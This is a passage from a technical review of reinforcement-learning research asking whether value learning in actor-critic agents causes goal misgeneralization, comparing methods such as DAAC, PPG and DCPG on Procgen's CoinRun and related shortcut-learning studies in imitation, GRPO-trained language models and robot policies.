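Function interference could distinguish a critic that relies on the coin from one that relies on the end wall if the test also included altered screens. After an update on an ordinary end-of-level screen, one would measure how much the critic's prediction changes for a screen with a coin in the middle of a level and for one with an end wall but no coin. The prediction for the coin screen would change more in a critic that relies on the coin, and the prediction for the wall screen would change more in one that relies on the wall. Repeating this during training, for both the actor's and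 the critic's outputs, would show when each feature starts to matter and whether value gradients affect the order.

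## Experiments that keep value gradients out of the policy's encoder

If value gradients damage the features that an actor shares with its critic, an agent should generalize better when those gradients don't reach the actor's encoder. Raileanu and Fergus tested such an agent, and it generalized better than PPO. But other groups sent more value information into the actor's encoder, and their agents also generalized better than PPO. All of these experiments test agents on new levels of the same kind as the training levels. In CoinRun, the coin is still at the end of those levels, so the score measures how often an agent gets there alive, not which goal it pursues.

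### DAAC and IDAAC

Decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), the agent that Raileanu and Fergus built, keeps the actor and the critic in separate networks. The policy network has an extra output, $A_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, that predicts the advantage, and it maximizes

$$J_t(\theta) = L^{\text{CLIP}}_t + \alpha_s\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t) - \alpha_a\big(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat{A}_t\big)^2.$$

This is PPO's objective with an advantage error in place of the value error. In each round, the policy network trains on the new data once and the value network trains on it nine times. PPO trains its single network on the data three times.

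An extended version, IDAAC, also tries to remove information about how far an episode has progressed. Another network, the discriminator, receives the policy encoder's features for two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first screen came earlier. The encoder learns to minimize

$$-\tfrac12 \ln D - \tfrac12 \ln(1-D),$$

which is lowest at $D = 0.5$, when the discriminator can only guess.

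The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. They scaled the scores so that PPO's average over the 16 games was 100. On new levels, DAAC scored 162.3, IDAAC 163.7 and phasic policy gradient (PPG) 152.2. On the training levels, DAAC scored 131.0, IDAAC 132.2 and PPG 144.5. DAAC therefore beat PPG only on new levels, as one would expect from a method that reduces overfitting.

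BigFish and Plunder account for about three fifths of DAAC's average lead over PPO, and in the median game DAAC scores about 30% higher. In CoinRun, PPO scored 8.6 out of 10 on new levels, DAAC 9.2 and IDAAC 9.4, so they failed 14%, 8% and 6% of those levels. In Maze, DAAC and PPO both scored 5.5 on new levels, but on the training levels DAAC scored 6.6 and PPO 9.1. DAAC's smaller generalization gap in Maze came entirely from scoring lower on the training levels.

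IDAAC's lead of 1.4 points over DAAC is too small to distinguish from chance. Once value gradients no longer reach the actor's encoder, removing information about progress seems to add little.

DAAC's critic still memorized levels, since its predictions in a Ninja level rose almost linearly, like those of PPO's critic. But DAAC's actor generalized better than PPO's, which suggests that a critic with its own encoder can memorize levels without doing much harm.

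### What the ablations show

Raileanu and Fergus also tested two agents that each differ from DAAC in one way. DVAC keeps the separate networks, but its policy network predicts values instead of advantages. AAC is a PPO agent with an added advantage output, so its single encoder receives policy, value and advantage gradients. With five runs per game, DAAC outperformed both agents in most games and performed comparably to them in CaveFlyer and Maze. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that value gradients hurt generalization even when advantages also train the encoder.

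The comparison with DVAC is more informative because DAAC and DVAC both have a separate critic and an extra loss on the actor's encoder. But DAAC usually did better on the training levels too. An agent that has learned less in training tends to score lower on new levels even if it has not overfitted, so slower learning may explain part of DVAC's lower score on new levels. Comparing the agents at equal training scores would show how much.

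The ablations do not show whether bootstrapping matters, because none of them varied the value target alone. Raileanu and Fergus describe DAAC's value targets as Monte Carlo, while PPO normally uses $\lambda$-returns. But DAAC also has separate encoders, an advantage loss and a different number of passes over the data, so its gain is not evidence that the change in targets helps.

DAAC does not eliminate bootstrapping either. It computes advantages from one-step errors with $\lambda = 0.95$, so the critic's predictions affect the advantages used to train the actor's encoder. If DVAC's extra output used the same Monte Carlo target as DAAC's critic, DVAC's lower scores would be evidence that value regression can do harm without bootstrapping.

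### Methods that add value gradients

PPG also has a separate value network, but it regularly trains the policy encoder to predict values. It alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the agent runs 32 rounds of PPO-style training and stores all the states and value targets. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value output on the policy encoder learns from the stored data by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\big(V_\theta(s) - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

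The second term measures how far the action probabilities have moved from their old values, so the features can change while the agent's behaviour stays nearly the same. An auxiliary phase uses 524,288 states, compared with 16,384 in one round of PPO, which runs 64 copies of a game for 256 steps each.

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Moon, Lee and Song, introduces delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), which uses one encoder for the actor and the critic. In the policy phase, the policy loss trains the network while a penalty keeps the value predictions close to their old values. In the auxiliary phase, the network learns values from a larger store of data while a penalty keeps the policy nearly fixed. All value learning therefore updates the encoder that the actor uses.

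The table compares scores on new levels in the two studies.

| Method | Value gradients in the actor's encoder | All games, Raileanu and Fergus | All games, Moon and colleagues | CoinRun, Raileanu and Fergus | CoinRun, Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Every round | 100 | 100 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| PPG | Every 32 rounds | 152.2 | 160.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| DAAC | None | 162.3 | 136.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
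| IDAAC | None | 163.7 | – | 9.4 | – |
| DCPG | Every 32 rounds | – | 184.5 | – | 8.5 |

DAAC beats PPG in Raileanu and Fergus's original study but clearly loses to it in a later study by Moon and colleagues. The results differ most in Plunder, where DAAC scored 20.7 in the original study and 5.6 in the later one. Moon and colleagues say the original DAAC results used different settings for each game. But Raileanu and Fergus report using the settings that were best overall, and their released code uses one set for all games by default, with game-specific settings as an option.

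Whichever ranking is right, PPG and DCPG are strong evidence against the simple claim that value gradients in the actor's encoder harm generalization. DCPG's high score could also come from better advantage estimates, so Moon and colleagues tested a version that took its advantages from a second value network, trained in the same way as PPG's. The delayed value loss then only trained the actor's encoder. This agent still did better than PPG on new levels in the four games they tested, which suggests that the delayed updates produced better features.

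CoinRun is an exception to the overall pattern. DAAC and IDAAC score highest, and DCPG scores slightly below PPO. All the scores are close to the maximum of 10, but the evidence from this game mildly favours keeping value gradients away from the actor.

### Level information and the size of batches

Garcin and colleagues investigated why removing value gradients helps PPO while adding them helps PPG. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with shared and with separate encoders, and measured how much information the features carry about the level, $I(Z;L)$. To estimate this, they took 4,096 steps from the trained agent's episodes and compared each step's features with those of its nearest neighbours. The estimate is high when steps with similar features usually come from the same level.

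When PPO's actor and critic had separate encoders, the actor's features carried 20% less information about the level than the shared encoder's features did, and the critic's carried 35% more. The researchers' upper bound on the generalization gap grows with the square root of the actor's level information, so a 20% reduction lowers it by about 11%. The proof uses the fact that actions depend on the screen only through the features, so they cannot contain more information about the level than the features do. An actor with little level information must therefore have a small gap, but an actor with a lot of it can still generalize well if its actions don't depend on that information.

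PPG seems to be such a case. The table shows how much of the level information in the screens the actor's features retained.

| Algorithm | Shared encoder | Separate actor encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% |

In PPG and DCPG, the actor's encoder learns to predict values in the auxiliary phase even when it is separate from the critic's, so only the PPO row shows the effect of removing value gradients altogether. The two methods with more level information in the actor also generalized better, so the amount of level information alone does not predict performance on new levels.

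The researchers resolve the conflict by splitting the value information in the features into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{shared across levels}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)}_{\text{specific to levels}}.$$

Suppose there are two equally common levels. In the easy one, a state is worth 9 if the path is clear and 7 if a saw is ahead. In the hard one, these values are 5 and 3. Half of the states in each level have a saw ahead. A feature that detects saws and a feature that only identifies the level each carry 0.69 nats of information about value, so both reduce the value error. Only the saw detector is useful in a new level, because its information is valid in both levels while the other feature's is level-specific.

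Batch size affects which features the encoder learns. Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase and found that the actor encoded more level information mainly because of the extra gradient updates. Scores and value information rose only when those updates used large, varied batches. They conclude that such batches help the encoder learn value information that applies across levels, and that this matters more for the actor than the choice of prediction target.

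An auxiliary phase of PPG uses much more data than a round of PPO. If an episode takes 100 steps, one round of PPO contains about 160 episodes, fewer than one for each of the 200 training levels. A network can reduce its value error by memorizing how a single episode turned out. An auxiliary phase of PPG contains about 26 episodes per level, so good and bad luck average out. The network can still learn the average return of each level, which is consistent with PPG's actor encoding a lot of information about the level.

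Part of the change in PPO may come from differences in the number of training passes. The shared network trained on each batch three times, while the separate actor trained on it once and the separate critic nine times. Extra updates raised level information in PPG, so these differences could have lowered the actor's level information and raised the critic's even if sharing had no effect. Training a shared agent with a single pass would show how much of the 20% reduction comes from removing value gradients.

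Three other results bear on how sharing an encoder might do harm:

- PPO with separate encoders outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. This counts against the idea that value features simply use up the encoder's capacity, at least as an explanation of scores on ordinary levels.
- Adding advantage prediction to PPO with separate encoders made no noticeable difference to its scores. Raileanu and Fergus expected separate networks to learn poorly without such an extra loss.
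- The separate actor's features carried 96% less information about which states follow one another than the shared features did, while the critic's carried more than four times as much. An actor can run right without tracking its progress through the level, but a critic needs to know how close the reward is.

The policy and value networks may not need to be completely separate. Hsu, of Kansas State University, cites recent research suggesting that partly separated networks generalize about as well as fully separated ones with less computation. If so, value gradients may do little to harm generalization in the layers the two networks still share.

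### A separate critic still influences the actor

Even when the policy and critic have separate encoders, the critic still influences which experience the agent collects, through the advantages used to train the policy. Garcin and colleagues tested this by giving only the critic an extra objective, MICo, which arranges the critic's features by differences in value. The agent then generally collected experience that contained more information about value, and it performed worse.

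MICo also increased memorization in the actor, whose features retained 60.4% of the available level information, up from 52.3%, although no gradients passed from the critic to the actor's encoder. The standard errors are about 3 points each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The amount of level information in the screens did not change significantly, so the advantages or the altered experience must have led the actor to keep more of it.

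The researchers' evidence against transfer through the advantages is about value information, so it does not rule out this effect on level information. The effect also makes any test with a moved coin harder to interpret. If an agent with separate encoders still ran past the coin, that would be evidence against harm through a shared encoder, but the critic could still have influenced the agent's goal in other ways.

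Advantage prediction in the actor had little effect by itself, and MICo in the critic was harmful, but combining them produced a sharp gain. The researchers suggest that the actor's objective can cancel the bias that the critic introduces into the data.

### Distillation as a test

Distillation removes value gradients by training a new network (the student) to copy a finished agent (the teacher). Lyle and colleagues used PPO agents trained on 10 levels of each Procgen game as teachers. Each student learned to reproduce its teacher's action probabilities on stored experience. The students' generalization gaps were no larger than the teachers' and often smaller. Lyle and colleagues reported significant improvements on new levels in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, but not in CoinRun.

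The researchers attribute the result to the absence of TD gradients and to the student's fixed targets. The experiment cannot separate their effects, because a student that copies a finished policy benefits from both.

Distillation also leaves the student's goal ambiguous, because the actions the student copies fit both seeking the coin and running to the end. How the student behaves when the coin is moved therefore depends on which features it happens to use.

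This makes distillation useful for testing the effect of a value loss. One could train two groups of students on the same recordings of a CoinRun agent, with one group copying only the actions and the other also predicting the recorded returns. Neither group would use a critic's advantages or collect its own data, so any difference in how often they seek a moved coin would come from the value loss. A third group could learn bootstrapped targets from the same recordings. The teacher might pass on a slight response to coins, like the one Langosco and colleagues found in their agent, but all the groups would receive it.

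### The missing test with a moved coin

No published study appears to have given an agent separate policy and value encoders, or distilled an agent, and then tested it with the coin or cheese moved. Researchers have already built agents close to four of the five conditions in the decisive experiment, but have scored them only on ordinary levels.

| Condition | Closest existing agent | Main difference |
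|---|---|---|
| Policy loss only | None | – |
| Separate encoders | PPO with separate encoders, Garcin and colleagues | Fewer passes for the actor than in shared PPO |
| Added Monte Carlo values | DVAC | Target of the extra output not certain |
| Added TD values | PPG with separate encoders | Value updates are delayed and use more data |
| Added advantages | DAAC | Critic's target differs from PPO's |

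Better scores on ordinary CoinRun levels cannot replace this test, because an agent that always runs to the end wall and never dies would score a perfect 10 on them. DAAC's improvement from 8.6 to 9.2 could mean that it dies less often while running right.

Distinguishing level-specific from shared information also doesn't separate the end wall from the coin, because the wall predicts reward in every training level. A feature that detects the wall scores as well on Garcin and colleagues' measure as one that detects the coin. Larger and more varied batches could therefore improve an agent's skills while strengthening the wall feature.

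IDAAC might even make coin-seeking less likely. The coin and the end wall both appear late in an episode, so a feature that detects either one helps the discriminator tell which of two screens came first. IDAAC's extra loss pushes the encoder to discard such features, and the actor can still run to the right without them. The loss has a weight of only 0.001, so the effect may be small, but DAAC, which lacks this loss, would be the better agent for a first test.

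The studies that do move the goal don't change the actor's encoder. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how the training method selects levels, Armstrong and colleagues added unlabelled images from the new levels, and Brown and Young varied the sequence of training goals.

The nearest exception uses a policy without an image encoder. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree as the policy. Its case study uses DistShift, a small grid-world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Like other methods, SYMPOL solved this task consistently, but the researchers could see from the tree that it had not learned the intended task. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient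 Descent* (2026) reports that the policy solved test environments with the goal and lava in other places only after retraining with random positions.

This suggests that an agent can learn the wrong rule even if no value loss trains an image encoder. But the layout in DistShift was fixed, so a memorized route would have been enough in training. Failure in a new layout could therefore be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. The experiment also had no matched agent with value gradients in its encoder.

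The missing experiment would need little new software, because Raileanu and Fergus released code that can train PPO, DAAC and IDAAC on CoinRun. The number of training levels would have to be raised from 200 to 100,000 to match how Langosco and colleagues trained their agents. At 25 million steps each, 85 runs would take about 2.1 billion steps, an eighth of what they would take at 200 million steps each. Some agents might need longer training to become equally skilled.

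## Shortcuts that arise without value memorization

An experiment with a moved coin could show whether value learning contributes to the wrong goal. Whether a program needs value learning to pick up such a shortcut is a separate question. If programs that never predict reward learn similar shortcuts, ordinary shortcut learning becomes a more plausible explanation of the wrong goal.

### Imitation without rewards

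Behavioural cloning trains a network to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. It uses no reward and no critic, so there are no value targets to memorize. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how shortcuts can still arise. In one example, a network learns to drive from images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. If it relies on the light, it will fail to brake when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

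They tested this by adding the previous action to the network's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action predicts the current one well. The networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but when they had to act themselves, they needed many more demonstrations to match networks without the extra input, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the game score. As with ordinary CoinRun levels, testing on new data of the same kind did not expose the shortcut.

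*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests use simplified environments with a deliberately added cue. But de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in which the cue was part of a natural input, the car's recent path. Networks that received the path predicted the expert's driving better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision counts varied widely, however.

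Most of these are capability failures, since the car crashes or the player loses. Robots trained by imitation are a closer parallel to the wrong goal in CoinRun. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently carried out "pick up the coke", a task from a different part of their training data. They also fine-tuned a policy on a real robot arm with two instructions, each recorded from its own camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy often carried out the wrong instruction. Its success rate was 20%, and human raters scored its tendency to do the wrong task at 0.6.

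Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both camera positions. The wrong-task score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%, although camera position still predicted the instruction perfectly for the two original objects. *CUPID* (2025) reports that a robot often pulled a book out sideways because the background was white, even when a second book was stacked on top. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

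These policies were trained without a reward, so they don't strictly meet the definition of goal misgeneralization. But they show that a network can competently do the wrong task without learning values.

### Reinforcement learning without a critic

Language models trained with rewards but no critic provide a test of whether shortcuts can arise without value memorization. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question in one half, such as a line imitating a web index entry on the factual questions. The cue did not indicate whether a particular question required a search.

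The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, explain, GRPO bypasses the critic by comparing several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Suppose the model gives eight answers, and the four that used search are right while the others are wrong. The right answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes searching more likely. The cue appears in all eight prompts, and the comparison cannot reveal whether the model should search because of the question or because of the cue.

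After training with the web-index cue, the model searched on 40.1% of grade-school maths problems that carried the cue and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. On harder maths problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. Before this training, no search cue had changed the search rate on maths by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the shortcut came from GRPO, not the model's earlier training.

Adding code-related cues to the maths questions had little effect on the model's use of Python. During training, the model's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions, but hardly at all on maths. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only once the model can use the tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since adding the code cues to factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

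They also varied how reliably a cue, an instruction to put the final answer inside tags, accompanied factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points this cue added to the search rate on maths problems.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Harder maths | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
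| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely disappears somewhere between 80% and 70%, though the exact threshold is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. Still, exceptions in a fifth of the cued questions did not remove the shortcut, while moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the one in CoinRun. One likely reason is that an unnecessary search barely hurts the model's performance. With the web-index cue, accuracy on grade-school problems was only 1.4 points lower than without it. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call that another language model judged unnecessary, the cues had almost no effect.

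The model had little opportunity to memorize, since 30 training steps with 64 questions each cover the training set only about twice. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce a shortcut without value regression, bootstrapping or memorized value targets. The model still tried to answer the question but used an unnecessary method, so the experiment does not show that it learned a wrong goal.

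### Habits that create their own correlations

In the experiments described so far, the misleading correlation was already in the data or the task. An agent can also create one through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can always see its own location. Suppose it learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the second step on, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

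The formal definition compares observing a situation with forcing it. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's features retain. The policy confounds these features if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same kind of difference appears in what happens next. The left side is the reward in states the policy actually visits. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that someone places the agent in any state with those features, whether or not the policy would go there. An agent that follows its habit and arrives at the green goal always gets +1. An agent placed there gets +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

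To disrupt the agents' habit of following fixed paths, the researchers tested them in a maze with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. Across 10 random seeds, the return of PPO agents in the icy maze first rose with training, then fell as the agents settled on fixed paths. The researchers also swapped the remembered signal in the network's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly affected the action near the end of the upper path. After 100,000 steps, it affected the action only at the start.

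The same pattern appeared in two other small worlds. In Key2Door, the agent normally collects a key on its way to a door, but in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns to ignore which row it is in, and then an obstacle forces it into a row it normally never enters.

DQN agents, which use bootstrapped targets, did well in all three tests when they trained on their last 100,000 steps of experience. With only the last 10,000 steps, DQN also failed in the Frozen T-Maze, but it recovered when it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. The success with 100,000 steps suggests that bootstrapped value regression isn't enough to produce this shortcut. The variety of the experience seems to matter more. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the failure in the T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

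An agent that slips on the ice and then walks to the wrong goal can still navigate, so its failure looks more like goal misgeneralization than the Pong agent's does. There is also only one maze, so a critic has no levels to distinguish. However, policy confounding cannot explain why the coin is at the end wall in CoinRun, since the level generator places it there.

### Advantages as a remedy for habits

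*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that a critic can protect an agent from these habits. A policy gradient method can weight each sampled action by its return, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, or by its advantage, which is the return minus a value estimate. The paper compares the two weightings for an agent whose features $\Phi(s)$ do not distinguish all states.

The baseline $V^\pi(\Phi(s))$ is then an average over every combination of state and action that the features lump together. Let $p$ be the share of one combination $(s,a)$ in this average, and let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average return of the others. Then $V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = p\,Q^\pi(s,a) + (1-p)\,\tilde{Q}$, and the advantage is

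$$A = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = (1-p)\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big).$$

The factor $1-p$ is smaller for more common combinations. Suau calculates the effect for Key2Door at the cell before the door, assuming the features contain only the agent's location. The correct move there is right if the agent has the key and left if it doesn't.

| Probability of the best action | Visits with the key | Right with key: return / advantage | Right without key: return / advantage | Left without key: return / advantage |
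|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 / 0.305 | 0 / −0.695 | 0.038 / −0.657 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 / 0.040 | 0 / −0.960 | 0.504 / −0.456 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 / 0.006 | 0 / −0.994 | 0.759 / −0.235 |

Suau's explanation is that advantages shrink the updates from common situations and enlarge those from rare ones. The shrinking is the more convincing part. With raw returns, every successful move to the right reinforces "move right here" with a weight of 1, even when the agent already does so reliably. With advantages, the weight falls to 0.006, so these updates stop overwriting what the agent learned earlier about the key. The enlarged updates are less informative than they look. In the first row, moving left without the key is correct, but its advantage is almost as negative as that of moving right. The gap between the two actions is 0.038, the same as with raw returns.

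A baseline does not change the average policy gradient, so it can help only because training uses small samples. PPO used batches of 32 steps in these experiments. Larger batches also made agents trained on returns more robust in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

In all three worlds, with 10 seeds each, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the normal and altered versions, while those trained on returns did poorly in the altered one. REINFORCE gave similar results. Suau's minimal version of REINFORCE had no setting for a value loss, so its agents trained on returns apparently learned the habit without a critic.

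PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to a common implementation detail, rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. In the last row of the table, moving right with the key has an advantage of 0.006, and moving left with it has −0.044. If a batch contained only these two cases in their usual proportions, rescaling would turn them into about 0.33 and −3. The update for moving right, the habitual action, would be about 55 times as large. In the experiments, PPO with rescaled advantages did poorly in the altered Key2Door.

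Another possible explanation for the benefit is that training on advantages helped mainly by keeping the agent's experience broad. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using various paths, while those trained on returns settled on one path per signal. Varied paths are enough to prevent policy confounding. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and the theorem assumes that the returns come at least partly from real rewards, not entirely from a learned model.

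Here, a critic used as a baseline may reduce shortcuts, whereas the memorization hypothesis predicts that a critic that trains the encoder will increase them. The same critic can serve as a baseline and train the encoder, so removing it would change both effects at once, and they could cancel out.

### A robot critic fixed at zero

Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WCM*, studied robot policies that take images and instructions as input and are trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. In one comparison, they disabled the critic in Flow-SDE, a variant of PPO, by setting its value to 0 for every observation. At similar success rates under the training conditions, the policy without a working critic succeeded more often under changed conditions. The researchers suggest that overfitting may be linked to the critic. With the ordinary critic, success under changed conditions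 also declined late in training.

This is some evidence that value learning can harm generalization, and comparing the policies at similar skill levels makes the evidence more informative. But the paper presents the comparison as training curves and gives no numerical difference. It also measures only success, and a robot can fail under changed conditions because it grasps badly rather than because it pursues the wrong goal. No test separated an intended goal from a proxy goal.

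The comparison does not identify the harmful part of the critic either. With $V = 0$, the advantage estimate becomes

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma\lambda\, r_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

This removes value regression and bootstrapped predictions, but also the baseline that Suau found helpful. It also gives early actions less credit for a distant success. Any of these changes could have affected the result, and the researchers did not measure memorization.

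Fei and colleagues mainly propose a critic that takes several recent images as input and learns to predict the next state along with the value. With one of the robot models, $\pi_{0.5}$, this critic also raised success under changed conditions, from 49.3% to 64.4%, while success under the training conditions barely changed (90.9% and 91.9%). This suggests that what a critic learns matters, and that learning values need not be harmful.

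The same paper describes a shortcut that may have come from a critic. When real robots learned to fold cloth and towels, a critic given only single images tended to make the arm press into the table. The researchers explain that reaching table height usually went with a successful grasp, and that a single image did not show the critic whether the contact was helping. The critic was a separate network, so it must have influenced the policy through the advantages and not through a shared encoder. The cue also applied across attempts, so this would be a case of value learning causing a shortcut without memorization. The explanation rests on the researchers' observation of the robots, and they did not test it separately.

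### Unnecessary causes can still contribute

The imitation and GRPO experiments show that shortcuts can arise without value regression, but they do not rule out an effect when it is present. Suppose 60% of CoinRun agents ignored a moved coin when no value gradients reached the actor's encoder, and 90% did when those gradients were present. Agents could then learn the wrong goal without value learning, but it would still account for a third of the cases among agents trained with those gradients.
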